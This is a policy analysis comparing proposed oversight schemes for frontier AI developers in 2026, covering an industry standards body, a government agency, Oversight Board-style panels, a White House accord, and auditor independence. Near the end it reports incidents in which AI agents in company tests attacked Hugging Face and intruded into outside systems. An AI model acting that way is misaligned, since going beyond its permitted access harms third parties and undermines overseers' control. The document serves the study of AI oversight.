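Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, while he was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

The AI version would also get its money from the industry and answer to the US government, Axios reported. Most board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize. Industry, government and developers of open models would also have seats. The body would test models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Its rules would cover every frontier model, including foreign and open ones. Hassabis wanted it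 to be operating by the end of 2026.

At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved themselves, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The fictional company Tarn shows how much depends on that second stage. Suppose Tarn submits its model on June 1 for release on July 1:

| Body finds the jailbreak | Ten-day filter is ready | If testing is voluntary | If a pass is compulsory |
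|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | June 21 | Tarn can launch on time with the filter | Tarn can launch on time if the model passes a new test by July 1 |
| June 26 | July 6 | Tarn can launch on July 1 without the filter | Tarn has to wait until at least July 6 |

In the first case, Tarn loses nothing from outside review because the body finds the problem early enough. Tarn's own testers found it four days before launch. But a review period of "up to" 30 days could last only two, so a voluntary system would work best for companies that submit their models early and are willing to wait.

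By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body along these lines, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht relayed. Elon Musk suggested that leading developers, including several Chinese companies, test one another's models. Competitors have the expertise to do this, but they have reasons to find fault with a rival's model, or to judge it leniently in return for the same treatment.

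Jay Clayton, the Trump administration's director of national intelligence, could permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Permission would not give the new body FINRA's powers. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body whenever the body's tests became inconvenient.

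Amodei would give the authority to the government instead. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Congress would have to create such an agency, so it would take longer to set up than a voluntary body, but it would be much harder for a company to escape its oversight.

### Advice from Meta's Oversight Board

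Members of Meta's Oversight Board have offered their own institution as a partial model. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) proposed independent bodies that decide specific questions about an AI company's conduct and publish their reasons. Members would come from many countries and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. Each body would control its own membership. The company could not take back a body's funding, and would have to obey its binding decisions and respond publicly to its nonbinding recommendations.

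They also wanted these bodies to apply standards that the company cannot change at its convenience. The standards could be external, such as international human rights law, or come from a charter the company has committed to in advance. This would have made a difference at Anthropic in 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one. A body that can only check whether a company followed its own policy has no grounds to object after such a change.

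In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) also drew on experience as a member of Meta's board to assess what AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He also ordered the sailors to ignore him if he asked to be untied, and most of the companies' promises have no equivalent of that order. According to Yoshino and Lemos, Nossel had similarly criticized Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude because it has no enforcement mechanism.

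In its October open letter to AI companies, the Oversight Board argued that an overseer must be independent of the companies it oversees, have members from varied backgrounds, and not work in isolation (Sina Finance, 2026).

These writers recommend the kind of institution they belong to, though Yoshino and Lemos concede that theirs is "far from perfect". An AI version would need more secure funding, since Meta can decline to pay more. An endowment would provide it, but a body that costs $30 million a year and spends 4% of its endowment annually would need $750 million at the start. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would cost each of them less up front and would not depend on any one company's goodwill.

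Timing is another problem, since Meta's board mostly acts after the fact. Yoshino and Lemos want AI oversight to come before a catastrophe, but their minimum requirements do not include approving releases in advance. A company could meet them all and still launch a model before the oversight body had considered it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although both have frontier safety frameworks. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

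The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. According to Stan, each company committed to the following:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
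| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Some of these commitments require little of companies that already have safety staff. OpenAI could probably use its Safety and Security Committee for the January meeting, and the companies have promised only to "aim" to hold one. The accord could change more at Nvidia and SpaceX, which have had less outside scrutiny of this kind than OpenAI or Anthropic.

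The auditors are the most important part, but it is unclear who they will be. The four outside groups in OpenAI's assessment pilot may not count as its auditor under the accord. The companies had 28 days between the meeting and the deadline, which is enough time to sign with a large accounting or consulting firm but not to train people who can judge a frontier model's cyber abilities.

The task force can do little to a company that misses a deadline. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the accord has no penalties. The task force's leaders have nevertheless warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the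 task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so the government could use the results to decide whether voluntary commitments are enough. At its first official meeting, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

The companies may need auditors whatever happens to the accord, since Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

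### The designs compared

| Design | Who chooses the overseers | Who pays | What they see | Power over a release | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord's auditors | Each company | Presumably each company | Not specified | None stated | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators, on the forum's terms | Each company, from independent groups | Not specified, but pay cannot depend on findings | What senior employees see | None, but they can publish and go to the board | Nobody yet; the FRONTIER Act would require evaluators by law |
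| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Not specified; most board members independent | The industry | Models up to 30 days before release | None | Nobody |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | As above | The industry | Models before release | Models must pass before US deployment | The US government |
| Yoshino and Lemos's boards | The members themselves | The company, irrevocably | Not specified | Binding decisions on some questions | Depends on the board's legal terms |
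| Amodei's agency | The government | Not specified | Not specified | Can block unsafe models | The government |

The designs would work better together, because embedded evaluators would see the most of a company's work and a compulsory standards body or an agency would have the most power. Evaluators could find a problem during training and report it to a regulator that can stop the release. A regulator working alone would have to rely on whatever the company submitted.

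### When the company pays the auditor

A simple calculation shows the conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor earns F dollars a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for n more years. If reporting a serious failure raises the chance of losing the contract by r, an honest report costs the auditor, on average,

r × F × n.

If an auditor expects five years of work at $5 million a year, and reporting honestly raises its chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, honesty costs it $10 million in expected fees. The auditor might still report honestly out of principle or fear for its reputation. But if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor for a fixed term, the added chance of losing the contract, r, falls to zero, and so does this expected loss.

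Financial auditing shows how much harm this conflict of interest can do. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded by compulsory fees.

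Companies still pay their auditors under this system, and inspectors still find many poor audits. In 2023, inspectors judged that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits examined. Inspectors choose many of the audits that look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across all companies. But the public knows about these failures because inspectors check the auditors' work, and the White House accord has no such check.

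A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a more thorough reform. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For some of the 473 plants in the study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

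The economists made several changes at once, so their main results cannot show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model could deceive its developer. But AI oversight could adopt all the changes. Developers could pay into a common fund, a standards body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

### When the industry captures its overseer

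Assigning auditors through a standards body does not help if the industry controls that body. FINRA has had serious failures. A review it commissioned after the financier Allen Stanford's roughly $7 billion fraud found that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings about him years earlier but had not investigated them properly.

An independent majority on the board offers some protection, depending on who chooses those members. If the companies nominate them, independence may only mean that they don't currently work for anyone in the industry. Independence is harder to achieve in AI because most people with the necessary expertise have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or might want a job there. Long waiting periods between working for a developer and serving on the board would help, but would also shrink the pool of candidates.

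A government agency can become dependent on a company too. The FAA had the legal power to block Boeing's 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Some of the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had made a flight-control system more powerful late in the design. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An AI agency with the same power could make the same mistake if it approved models based on the developer's summaries. This risk is the best argument for combining such an agency with embedded evaluators.

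### Political pressure on government testers

The US government has already delayed frontier releases. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, Axios reported. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted, to avoid the same treatment. It released the model publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

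No private board has shown comparable power over several developers at once. But without clear rules, a government can use that power for purposes other than safety. Even if the June order was entirely about safety, a developer in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon, could reasonably wonder whether its next model would be tested fairly.

The government's testers have limited protection from this kind of pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Staff who report to the president's advisers may find it harder to fail a model the president wants released,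 or to pass one from a company he dislikes, though this does not show that anyone changed a test result.

Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. The government may have good reason to classify information from tests for weapons-related abilities, but it can also use classification against its critics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how, after the Second World War, American officials investigated nuclear scientists in the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had campaigned for civilian control, and often denied their lawyers relevant information on grounds of national security.

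One response is to have several overseers. An article in Just Security proposed a mix of independent boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and user councils that would answer to neither companies nor governments. A president or chief executive would find it hard to control all of them. These groups could expose a suspicious test result, but somebody with legal authority would still have to block the release. Congress could give CAISSI's leaders fixed terms and require them to publish at least whether each model had passed.

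### Models the public never gets

Most of these designs focus on the period before a release, but some of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its past evaluations and found three intrusions into outside systems that it had not noticed at the time. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's test environments had not been sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. A standards body that received the models 30 days before release would have received them too late to prevent any of these incidents.

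Compulsory testing before release could give companies more reason to keep their strongest models from overseers. If a model might fail the tests, the company can keep it in-house for research, which needs no outside approval. Overseers would then see only the weaker models that the company chose to sell.

Lawmakers could tie review to what a model can do instead of when it goes on sale. A developer would have to notify the overseer once early tests suggested that a model could, for example, break into well-protected systems, and would need approval before giving it access to the company's network. The overseer would depend on the developer to run those tests and report the results honestly, unless embedded evaluators were there to see them.

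Evaluators would also need a way to stop a test that was going wrong. When OpenAI's staff advised in June against stopping the cyber tests, an outside evaluator who was present could have disagreed and called a director. But the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would not have given the evaluator authority to halt the tests.
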